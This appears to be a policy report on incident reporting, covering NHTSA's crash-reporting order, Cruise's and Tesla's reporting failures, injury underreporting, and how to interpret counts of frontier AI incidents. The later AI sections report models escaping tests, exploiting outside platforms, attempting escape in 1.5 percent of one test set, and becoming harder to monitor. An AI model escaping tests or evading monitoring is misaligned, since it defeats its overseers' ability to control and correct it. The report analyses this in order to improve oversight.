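The order covers two kinds of technology. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi. The order covers a crash only if the system was on, or someone tried to turn it on, at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Without this window, a system could hand back control a second before impact and the company could say a human was driving.

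The reporting deadline runs from the day the company has "notice" of the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines notice as information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not the company has verified it. At first, companies had one day to report the more serious crashes and had to send an update on the tenth day, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021). An amendment in May 2023 gave them five days to report less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023). The latest amendment took effect on 16 June 2025.

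| Event | May 2023 to June 2025 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | 1 day | 5 days |
| Airbag deployment | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away, automated driving | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away, Level 2 | 5 days | No report for this reason alone |
| Other property damage, automated driving | Monthly, any amount | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
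| A month with no crashes | Report required | No report |

The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. A company that files one report 90 days late could owe about $2.5 million, which is more than California can fine a frontier developer for never reporting a critical safety incident.

NHTSA made the 2025 changes to save companies work and to concentrate on crashes that might reveal a defect. It now estimates that the order takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. Its experience with thousands of reports suggested that those on minor bumps rarely helped it find defects, so it had good reason to stop requiring them. Dropping the monthly report for companies with no crashes to report is harder to defend, because a company that files no crash reports no longer has to state in writing that it had none to file.

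In 2026 NHTSA reviewed the order again and received fourteen comments. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) announced in May that the order would stay unchanged, although the agency plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses, total mileage or independent verification. It argued that verification would delay reports, which it wants while the evidence is fresh. That is a fair objection to checking every report before filing, but an auditor could check a sample afterwards. NHTSA does compare the reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, though its notice gives no estimate of how many unreported crashes this finds.

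### How the 2025 amendment breaks the time series

Suppose a robotaxi company has 100 crashes a month, and in 25 of them another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and causes less than $1,000 of damage. Under the old rule the company reports all 100. Under the new rule it reports 75, so monthly reports fall by a quarter although the danger hasn't changed. OSHA's decision to reclassify butterfly bandages had the same kind of effect on injury counts. If the company's mileage also grows by a third, it has about 133 crashes and reports 100, the same number as before the amendment.

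Other changes in 2025 affect the comparison. If a car's manufacturer and its operator both knew of a crash, both used to report it, but now one report is usually enough. NHTSA's charts now sort crashes by which system was on, rather than which system the car was equipped with. The agency publishes the data from before and after 16 June 2025 in separate files, which should discourage people from simply combining them.

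An analyst can avoid most of the problem by comparing only crashes that both versions of the order cover, such as those in which an airbag deployed. Identifying those crashes requires a close reading of the order. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major crashes, wrote in March 2026 that Level 2 tow-away crashes were still reportable, but the order limits the tow-away criterion to automated driving systems.

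In its 2026 review, NHTSA kept the 30-second window partly because changing it could make trends harder to compare. For the same reason, it could have asked companies in 2025 to report under both sets of thresholds for a few months.

### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

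Cruise staff met several regulators the next day. According to a review that Cruise later commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff tried to play the full video at the meetings, but connection problems interrupted it at some, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The company also left it out of its early written reports to NHTSA and its account to journalists.

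California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that Cruise had shown it only the footage up to the first stop. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked Cruise for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November.

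In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay fines of $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi services, and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish a deliberate plan to mislead them. Cruise paid for the review, but even by the law firm's account, Cruise left officials to work out the most important fact for themselves.

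Cruise did file a report, so a study that matched crashes against reports would have counted this crash as captured. Only someone who compared the written account with the video could have found the omission, so an audit of AI incidents needs to check what the reports contain as well as how many there are.

Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, but losing its permits shut down its main business. The DMV suspended the permits for safety reasons as well as for the misleading account, so the shutdown was only partly a penalty for poor reporting. Still, a regulator that can withdraw a company's permission to operate has far more influence than one that can only fine it, and California's emergency office can't withdraw that permission from a frontier developer.

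### Tesla's late reports

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025) because the agency had received many reports several months or more after the crashes. According to Claims Journal (2025), Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed the problem.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, sent to Tesla in September 2025, lists 123 reports with potentially worrying delays, equal to about 5 percent of the Level 2 reports Tesla had filed by the end of that year. These reports may still have been on time, because the deadline runs from when the company has notice of a crash. A report filed seven months after a crash meets the deadline if the company learned of the crash the day before filing. NHTSA therefore asked when Tesla first had notice of each crash. It also asked about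 system outages and faulty communication modules in the cars, and whether Tesla had failed to report crashes that customers had described in complaints or warranty claims.

Tesla's answers were due on 6 November 2025. The inquiry appears to still be open, with no published finding or penalty. The latest known letter in the public file is one NHTSA sent on 10 October 2025.

A separate investigation shows why late reports matter. NHTSA is examining whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which is a Level 2 system despite its name, copes with glare, dust and other poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) includes a fatal crash on 28 November 2023 that Tesla reported about seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The summary doesn't say when Tesla learned of the crash. Tesla began work on an update to the relevant software the day after it filed the report.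 It also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, and the agency believes this may have caused underreporting.

### Crashes the manufacturer never hears about

Tesla at least collects a lot of data from its cars, but Ford learned of two fatal crashes in early 2024 only from outside sources. Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles on highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people in total. Ford learned of the first crash nearly two weeks later from a post on an online forum, and of the second about a month later, when federal investigators called. Both cars could send data to Ford, but the company had not designed the system to transmit whether an airbag had gone off.

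NTSB's *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* compares the number of Level 2 incidents each manufacturer reported from July 2021 to December 2025. Tesla reported 2,439, about 85 percent of the total. Ford reported 35, and nine other manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. Yet by the 2023 model year, more than half of new cars from major manufacturers other than Tesla could have Level 2 features. The NTSB concluded that Level 2 crashes are probably underreported.

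Data transmitted by the car was the source for 83 percent of Tesla's reports. Without those reports, Tesla would still have reported about 415 crashes, almost as many as the roughly 430 from all other manufacturers combined. Some of the gap between Tesla and the other manufacturers may therefore reflect how many Teslas are on the road, how often their drivers use the system, or how well it works. The published counts can't be used to separate these explanations.

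Companies must report only the crashes they have notice of, so a company that collects little data has little to report. Consumer Reports (2026) asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to identify crashes whenever they have the technical ability to do so. NHTSA replied that its definition of notice already covers information from any source. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a broad definition makes no difference if the company receives no information about a crash. The NTSB recommends requiring new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of any reportable crash. For AI developers, the equivalent would be a duty to monitor test runs and search the logs.

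### Redactions, duplicates and missing mileage

Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. A company must mark the specific words it wants withheld from the narrative and justify the request. Consumer Reports argues that details of a crash on a public road should almost never be secret. The narrative matters most because the other fields in a report could all be accurate without revealing that a car had dragged someone, as a Cruise car did.

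NHTSA also removes the exact date and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number to protect privacy. This makes it harder for outsiders to match a report with a police record, as researchers did with injury claims.

One crash can produce several reports, because companies must send updates and more than one company may report the same crash with different information. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says the agency gives reports of the same crash a shared code, but the code can be missing or wrong if a company entered the vehicle details incorrectly. Counting each row in the file as a separate crash will therefore give too high a total.

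The largest gap is mileage. Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how far their vehicles drive or how many they have. Suppose one company has 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another has 20 in 2 million. The first has five times as many crashes but only a fifth of the crash rate, and the file contains only the crash counts. NHTSA says the order is an early warning system, not a scorecard, and that it can ask for mileage in a particular investigation. That may be enough for its inspectors, but the public can't calculate a company's crash rate unless the company publishes its mileage.

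### Comparing automated cars with human drivers

Even with mileage data, a fair comparison between robotaxis and human drivers needs a comparably complete count of human crashes. Robotaxi companies must report many small collisions, and cameras and sensors make these hard to miss. When two people scrape bumpers in a car park, they often exchange phone numbers and leave without calling the police. NHTSA's *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019* (Blincoe et al., 2023) estimates that police reports miss about 60 percent of property-damage-only crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes.

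If police record only 40 percent of property-damage crashes, the true number is 2.5 times the recorded one (1 / 0.4). Suppose police records show four such crashes per million miles for human drivers, and a robotaxi fleet reports five. The robotaxis' crash rate then appears 25 percent higher than the human rate. Correcting for underreporting raises the human rate to ten, which is twice the robotaxis' rate.

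In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) used the 32 percent estimate to correct the human rate of crashes with a reported injury. Waymo's driverless cars had about 0.6 of these crashes per million miles, about 80 percent below the corrected human rate of 2.80. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 1.90 (2.80 × 0.68), and Waymo's rate would still be about 70 percent lower.

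The researchers work for Waymo, which has an interest in the result. Outsiders can check the crash counts against NHTSA's public file but depend on Waymo for the mileage. The 32 percent figure is a national estimate based partly on a telephone survey, and drivers in San Francisco or Phoenix may report more or fewer of their crashes. If police there missed half of all injury crashes, the reduction would be about 85 percent.

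A separate comparison in the same study counted only police-reported crashes for both Waymo and human drivers, so it needed no correction. Waymo's rate was 2.1 per million miles, 55 percent lower than the human rate of 4.68. People may be more likely to call the police about a car with no driver, which would inflate Waymo's rate relative to the human one.

### Why crashes are easier to verify than most AI incidents

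Ford didn't know about the Philadelphia crash for a month, but investigators could still reconstruct it in detail. It happened at a known place on Interstate 95, so police came and questioned the driver, who said the car had been in "auto drive" mode. A witness had seen the Ford pass at high speed. The first car it struck was badly crushed, and that car's recorder, which Ford did not control, showed that the car had been standing still. The Ford had saved six images from its forward camera, taken from two seconds before the impact to three seconds after.

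Few AI incidents leave as much evidence as a vehicle crash. When an agent enters a company's server, an investigator may have no obvious place to go, and the victim may not be able to tell which developer was responsible. If the agent only copies a file, nothing is visibly damaged. Nobody sees it happen, and an engineer may read the transcript only weeks later.

AI developers may have better recordings than carmakers, because a full transcript can show every command an agent issued and its written reasoning. But the developer holds the transcript and may delete it. Cruise also held the best recording of its crash, and the DMV got the rest of that recording only because another agency had mentioned the car's second movement. A regulator can't ask for the missing part of an AI transcript unless someone has told it about the incident.

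## Interpreting a published AI incident count

Suppose a state agency announces that AI developers reported 12 incidents this year. The number alone doesn't show whether AI became safer or more dangerous. To interpret it, a reader needs to know which events the agency counted, who searched for them, what consequences companies faced for reporting, who checked the reports, and how much AI activity the reports cover.

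### Five questions about "12 incidents"

The first thing to check is a count's scope, because publishers define an incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database counts any "alleged harm or near harm event", while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. If an agent almost deletes a hospital's records, the event belongs in the first count but not the second.

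The count also depends on when incidents are reviewed. Under the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the yearly summary, first due on 1 January 2027, covers the critical safety incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed since its previous report. An incident that a developer reports in December may therefore appear in the next year's total, and a backlog of reviews would lower the count even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

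The unit of counting can matter more than either. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 entries described one person's suicide. Of the 2025 entries, six described individual people, three reported safety tests in which chatbots gave such answers, and three described harm to many people at once. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

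The count also depends on who looked for incidents and how. A company that relies on what its staff happen to notice will find fewer incidents than one that searches all its test logs. If a state has five developers and only one of them searched, a count of 12 incidents may mostly reflect that company's search. The method may also have changed during the year. After July 2026, several developers began to look for break-ins that they had previously missed.

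The risks of reporting also change. California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026 could make other developers more reluctant to report doubtful events, which would lower the count for 2027. A new safe harbour for developers that report incidents could raise the count.

An agency may announce that its staff reviewed every report. Such a review can remove false and duplicate reports, but it can't reveal incidents that no company reported. Finding those requires searching the companies' records or comparing the reports with records the companies don't control. Readers can then ask how many incidents were found this way and what share of them the companies had already reported.

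Finally, the meaning of a count depends on how much activity it covers. Twelve incidents in 100,000 test runs is a rate 100 times higher than 12 in 10 million. The best denominator is the number of opportunities for the event to happen. For escapes from tests, that might be the hours agents ran with access to tools. For harmful advice about suicide, it would be the number of conversations in which users raised the subject, not all conversations.

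Suppose agents run for twice as many hours as the year before, and incidents rise from 12 to 18. The total has risen by 50 percent, but the rate per hour has fallen by a quarter. Mengesha and colleagues would call this pattern "mitigating", because use has grown but each use has become less harmful. An engineer judging whether a safeguard works needs the rate, while an official deciding how many investigators to hire needs the total.

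Good denominators are rare. Abraham and colleagues could divide automated-vehicle incidents by the miles that companies report to California. For deepfakes (fake images, video or audio of real people), they had to estimate use from the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Bookmarks show interest in a program but don't measure how often people use it.

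### From the reported count to the true number

If every report is genuine and describes one incident, a reported count equals the true number of incidents within the reporting system's scope multiplied by the capture rate, the share of those incidents that the system records. The count can therefore rise while incidents become less common, if companies get better at reporting them.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
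|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Capture rate | 30% | 60% | Doubled |
| Reported incidents | 30 | 48 | +60% |

A newspaper with only the bottom row could report that AI incidents rose 60 percent in a year when they actually fell 20 percent.

Nobody knows the capture rate for AI incidents, but a reader can still set bounds on the true number of incidents by dividing the published count by the highest and lowest plausible rates. If companies report between 10 and 60 percent of incidents, then 12 reports imply between 20 and 120 incidents. If the rate could be as low as 0.5 percent, the upper bound is 2,400. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, as the range from 20 to 2,400 does. Twelve would still be a minimum, provided the reports are genuine, distinct and within scope.

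Comparing two years requires less information. In the example, the count rose by 60 percent, so true incidents fell only if the capture rate rose by more than that. A reader can judge whether reporting could plausibly have improved that much without knowing either year's rate. A new legal duty to report or a company's first full search of its logs could easily have that effect. If the definition, the search methods and the disincentives to report all stayed the same, most of the rise is probably real.

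Small counts also vary by chance. If safety and reporting stay the same and the average is 12 reports a year, about 95 percent of years will have between 6 and 19. A rise from 12 to 16 is therefore weak evidence that either has changed.

A published count of zero does not rule out many incidents. If each incident has a 30 percent chance of reaching the regulator, eight incidents will produce no reports about 6 percent of the time. If the chance is 10 percent, 28 incidents will produce none about 5 percent of the time. These calculations assume that each incident is reported independently of the others, but a company that hides one incident will probably hide others, so a count of zero is weaker evidence of few incidents than the calculations suggest.

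### Comparing minor incidents with ones that are hard to hide

A severity check can help distinguish a change in safety from a change in reporting. It compares minor events, which companies can easily leave out, with events too serious to hide. If work becomes safer, both should usually fall. If reports of sprains fall by half while deaths stay level, employers may be reporting a smaller share of the sprains that occur. Britain's rail regulator used this reasoning when it noticed that Network Rail was reporting too few minor injuries for its number of major ones.

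The check assumes that the true ratio of minor to serious events stays about the same. A new harness could prevent fatal falls but not strained backs, which would change the ratio even with perfect reporting.

*The Relationship between Free Press and Under-Reporting of Non-Fatal Occupational Injuries* compares this ratio across 39 countries. The median country had 29.5 deaths for every 10,000 reported injuries. The United Kingdom had 5.3, while Kyrgyzstan had 1,564.9, or nearly one death for every six reported injuries. If Kyrgyzstan's true ratio matched the median, its official count would include only about 2 percent of its injuries. This estimate is very rough because countries have different industries and define a reportable injury differently, but no plausible mix of industries would make nearly a sixth of work injuries fatal.

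### Construction deaths and injuries across US states

The severity check gave a stranger result within the United States, where states with lower reported injury rates in construction tended to have higher death rates. *States with low non‐fatal injury rates have high fatality rates and vice‐versa* (Mendeloff and Burns, 2013) compared states' construction industries from 2003 to 2008, using injury rates from the SOII and death rates from the Bureau's separate census of fatal injuries. The correlation between the two rates was between −0.30 and −0.70, where zero would mean no relationship.

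*Measuring Workplace Risks across States* (Mendeloff and Gray, 2020) found a correlation of −0.37 between reported injury rates and death rates across 24 states from 1996 to 2014. Georgia's construction employers reported injuries at half Wisconsin's rate, but Georgia's death rate was 2.5 times as high, so Georgia had five times as many deaths per reported injury. If the true ratio of deaths to injuries was the same in both states, the share of injuries that were reported in Georgia was a fifth of the share in Wisconsin.

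Politicians have drawn the wrong conclusion from reported injury rates. In 1999, when Congress considered requiring employers to have safety programmes, opponents pointed out that California, Washington and Oregon already required them and had above-average rates of injuries with lost workdays. But all three states also had death rates well below the average.

Mendeloff and Gray think that employers in some states suppress more injury reports and also care less about safety. Other explanations could account for part of the pattern:

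- **Insurance rules.** In states where workers wait seven days for compensation, reported injury rates are 30 to 40 percent lower than in states with a three-day wait. Some workers probably go back to work hurt because they can't afford a week without pay. If they can do their normal job, their injury no longer counts as one with days away, even if the employer follows the rules.
- **Labour markets.** RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012) notes that the states with low injury rates and high death rates tended to be in the South, with lower wages and weaker unions. Weak unions could make work more dangerous and also make workers more afraid to report, without employers deliberately hiding anything.
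- **Different accidents.** Deaths and minor injuries often have different causes. Mendeloff and Gray excluded deaths from violence and most transport accidents, and reply that unrelated causes would produce a correlation near zero, not a negative one.
- **Different kinds of building work.** Heavy construction has more deaths. But adjusting for the mix of work made little difference, and the correlation was even more strongly negative among specialist contractors alone.

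The reply about different accidents is good but incomplete. Mendeloff and Burns found a much smaller negative correlation when they compared fatal falls from heights with non-fatal ones. This may be because even a non-fatal fall from a roof is hard to hide. It may also be because comparing the same kind of accident removes a real difference between states, in which case differences in reporting explain less of the overall pattern.

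The number of states is also small. By a standard approximation, a correlation of −0.37 across 24 states has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.67 to just above zero. Mendeloff and Burns found negative correlations in two separate periods, which adds support, but both periods probably included most of the same states and employers. The evidence is strong enough to reject a low reported injury rate as proof of safety, but not to estimate how much of the gap between Georgia and Wisconsin comes from employers hiding injuries.

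An AI regulator would struggle to apply the same check, because even victims do not always notice a serious AI incident. The regulator should therefore compare companies' reports of minor incidents with the incidents that outsiders discovered, whatever their severity. It should question a developer that has reported no near misses when victims have traced three break-ins to its models. But a drop from five such break-ins one year to four the next is too small to distinguish from chance.

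### How far the comparison with injuries holds

The argument for using injury evidence is that employers and AI developers both keep the main record of their own failures and can lose money by sharing it, so the incentives that led plants to log fewer injuries should affect developers too. The argument against using it is that a capture rate also depends on the kind of event and on who else records it, and AI incidents differ from injuries in several relevant ways.

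An injured worker usually knows about the injury and can complain if it's missing from the log. When an AI agent copies a file, the file's owner may never find out. In this respect, the incident is more like work-related asthma, which patients and doctors often miss, than a broken wrist. AI incident reports are therefore less reliable than injury logs, because there may be nobody outside the company who can correct an omission.

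AI incident reports are also less reliable because no doctor or insurer is involved. It is harder to measure how unreliable they are without a second list to match them against.

AI incident reports also lack a long history of comparable cases. Decades of workplace injury records help analysts recognise an implausible ratio or a sudden fall. AI has no normal ratio yet, and developers release new models every few months that may fail in new ways. AI counts are therefore a less reliable guide to trends, though the problem should shrink if regulators keep their definitions stable.

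Unlike a workplace injury, an AI model may evade the program that monitors it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If they are, AI incident reports could become less reliable as models become more capable, and the count might even fall while the danger grew.

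There are few frontier AI developers, so a regulator can question every one of them, which should make their incident reports more reliable than workplace injury reports. However, it also means that one company's failure to report has a larger effect on the total. Suppose five developers have 20 incidents each and report half of them, for a total of 50. If one stops reporting, the total falls to 40, whereas one warehouse that stopped logging injuries would barely change the national injury count.

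This advantage also disappears outside the frontier companies. Matias and Zhang write that by early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and that half of the agents people downloaded were designed to run in unconstrained environments. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A regulator trying to count incidents among all these users would have the same problem OSHA has in counting injuries at small employers, and it would probably be worse.

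Frontier developers can afford trained incident staff, which should make their reports more reliable. But even Michigan's large employers failed to report nearly a third of their workers' amputations, and a developer can also pay lawyers to argue that an event falls outside the definition of an incident.

The main advantage of AI reports is that developers can log almost everything their models do in tests. They can search last year's transcripts with this year's monitoring program, whereas nobody can go back and watch last year's warehouse floor. The share of 2026 incidents that are counted could therefore keep rising through 2027. Regulators should publish incidents by the date they happened and revise earlier years, so that readers don't mistake a late discovery for a new danger. If developers keep complete logs, search them well and let auditors sample them, AI reports could become more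 reliable than injury logs, though no law currently requires all of this.

Some of these differences would raise the capture rate for AI incidents and others would lower it, and nobody has measured by how much. Borrowing a capture rate from injury research would therefore be a mistake. Dividing 12 reported AI incidents by the rates for Washington's compensation claims (70 percent), Michigan's amputations (42 percent) and the early review of harm in hospitals (14 percent) gives estimated totals of 17, 29 and 86. The injury studies don't show which estimate is closest, or whether the true number is outside this range. Capture rates in those studies vary widely with the kind of event and the kind of reporter, which is a reason to measure the rate for AI directly.

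### "Dozens" and "tens of thousands" of incidents in 2026

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have published a total for incidents involving frontier AI. California's first summary was not yet due. According to Uuk, the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened. Even if the Commission gets an answer, it may not lead to a published total. Mengesha and colleagues note that different EU bodies receive different types of incident reports, and that no rule requires anyone to combine or publish them.

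The nearest thing to an official figure comes from the Governor of California, whose November announcement of proposed new powers over AI companies mentions "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The announcement gives no dates, list of companies, counting method or measure of activity. The Governor was also arguing for more regulation. Readers can take the figure as a sign that California officials know of more than a handful of escapes, but they can't calculate anything from it.

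The press has reported a much larger figure. In September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers a disclosure of six. The two figures needn't contradict each other, because OpenAI chose six reports to describe publicly, while Mills's unnamed sources were counting every step that outside evaluators would consider problematic.

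That scope is broad enough to include failed attempts to get past a safeguard as well as hijacked websites and escapes from tests. Some incidents happened in tests designed to make models misbehave, and most are not known to have caused real-world harm. Many might not meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, or even the federal guidance's broader definition of a control incident.

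The companies and researchers were looking for incidents, so the figure probably includes many events that nobody would have noticed a year earlier. Nobody had to sign a report or accept legal responsibility for the number. Anthropic had asked an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour, but Mills mentions no outside check of the total. The sources expected the total to grow.

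The denominator is the weakest part, because Mills's sources said only that companies each conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. If 20,000 incidents came from 500,000 runs, one run in 25 had a problem. If they came from a number closer to the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic reviewed, the rate would be about one in 24,000. The article also mentions that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs in one set of tests. Anthropic designed those tests so that the model couldn't complete the task without escaping, so that rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

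Mills concludes that the problem is "orders of magnitude more complex" than the public knows. The figure suggests that companies know of far more odd behaviour than they have disclosed. It doesn't show that serious break-ins are thousands of times more common than the public thinks, because most of the newly counted events are probably much less serious. It also can't show a trend, because nobody has counted the same events in the same way for an earlier year. California's first summary could list no critical safety incidents without contradicting Mills's figure, which covers a much broader range of events than the state's definition.
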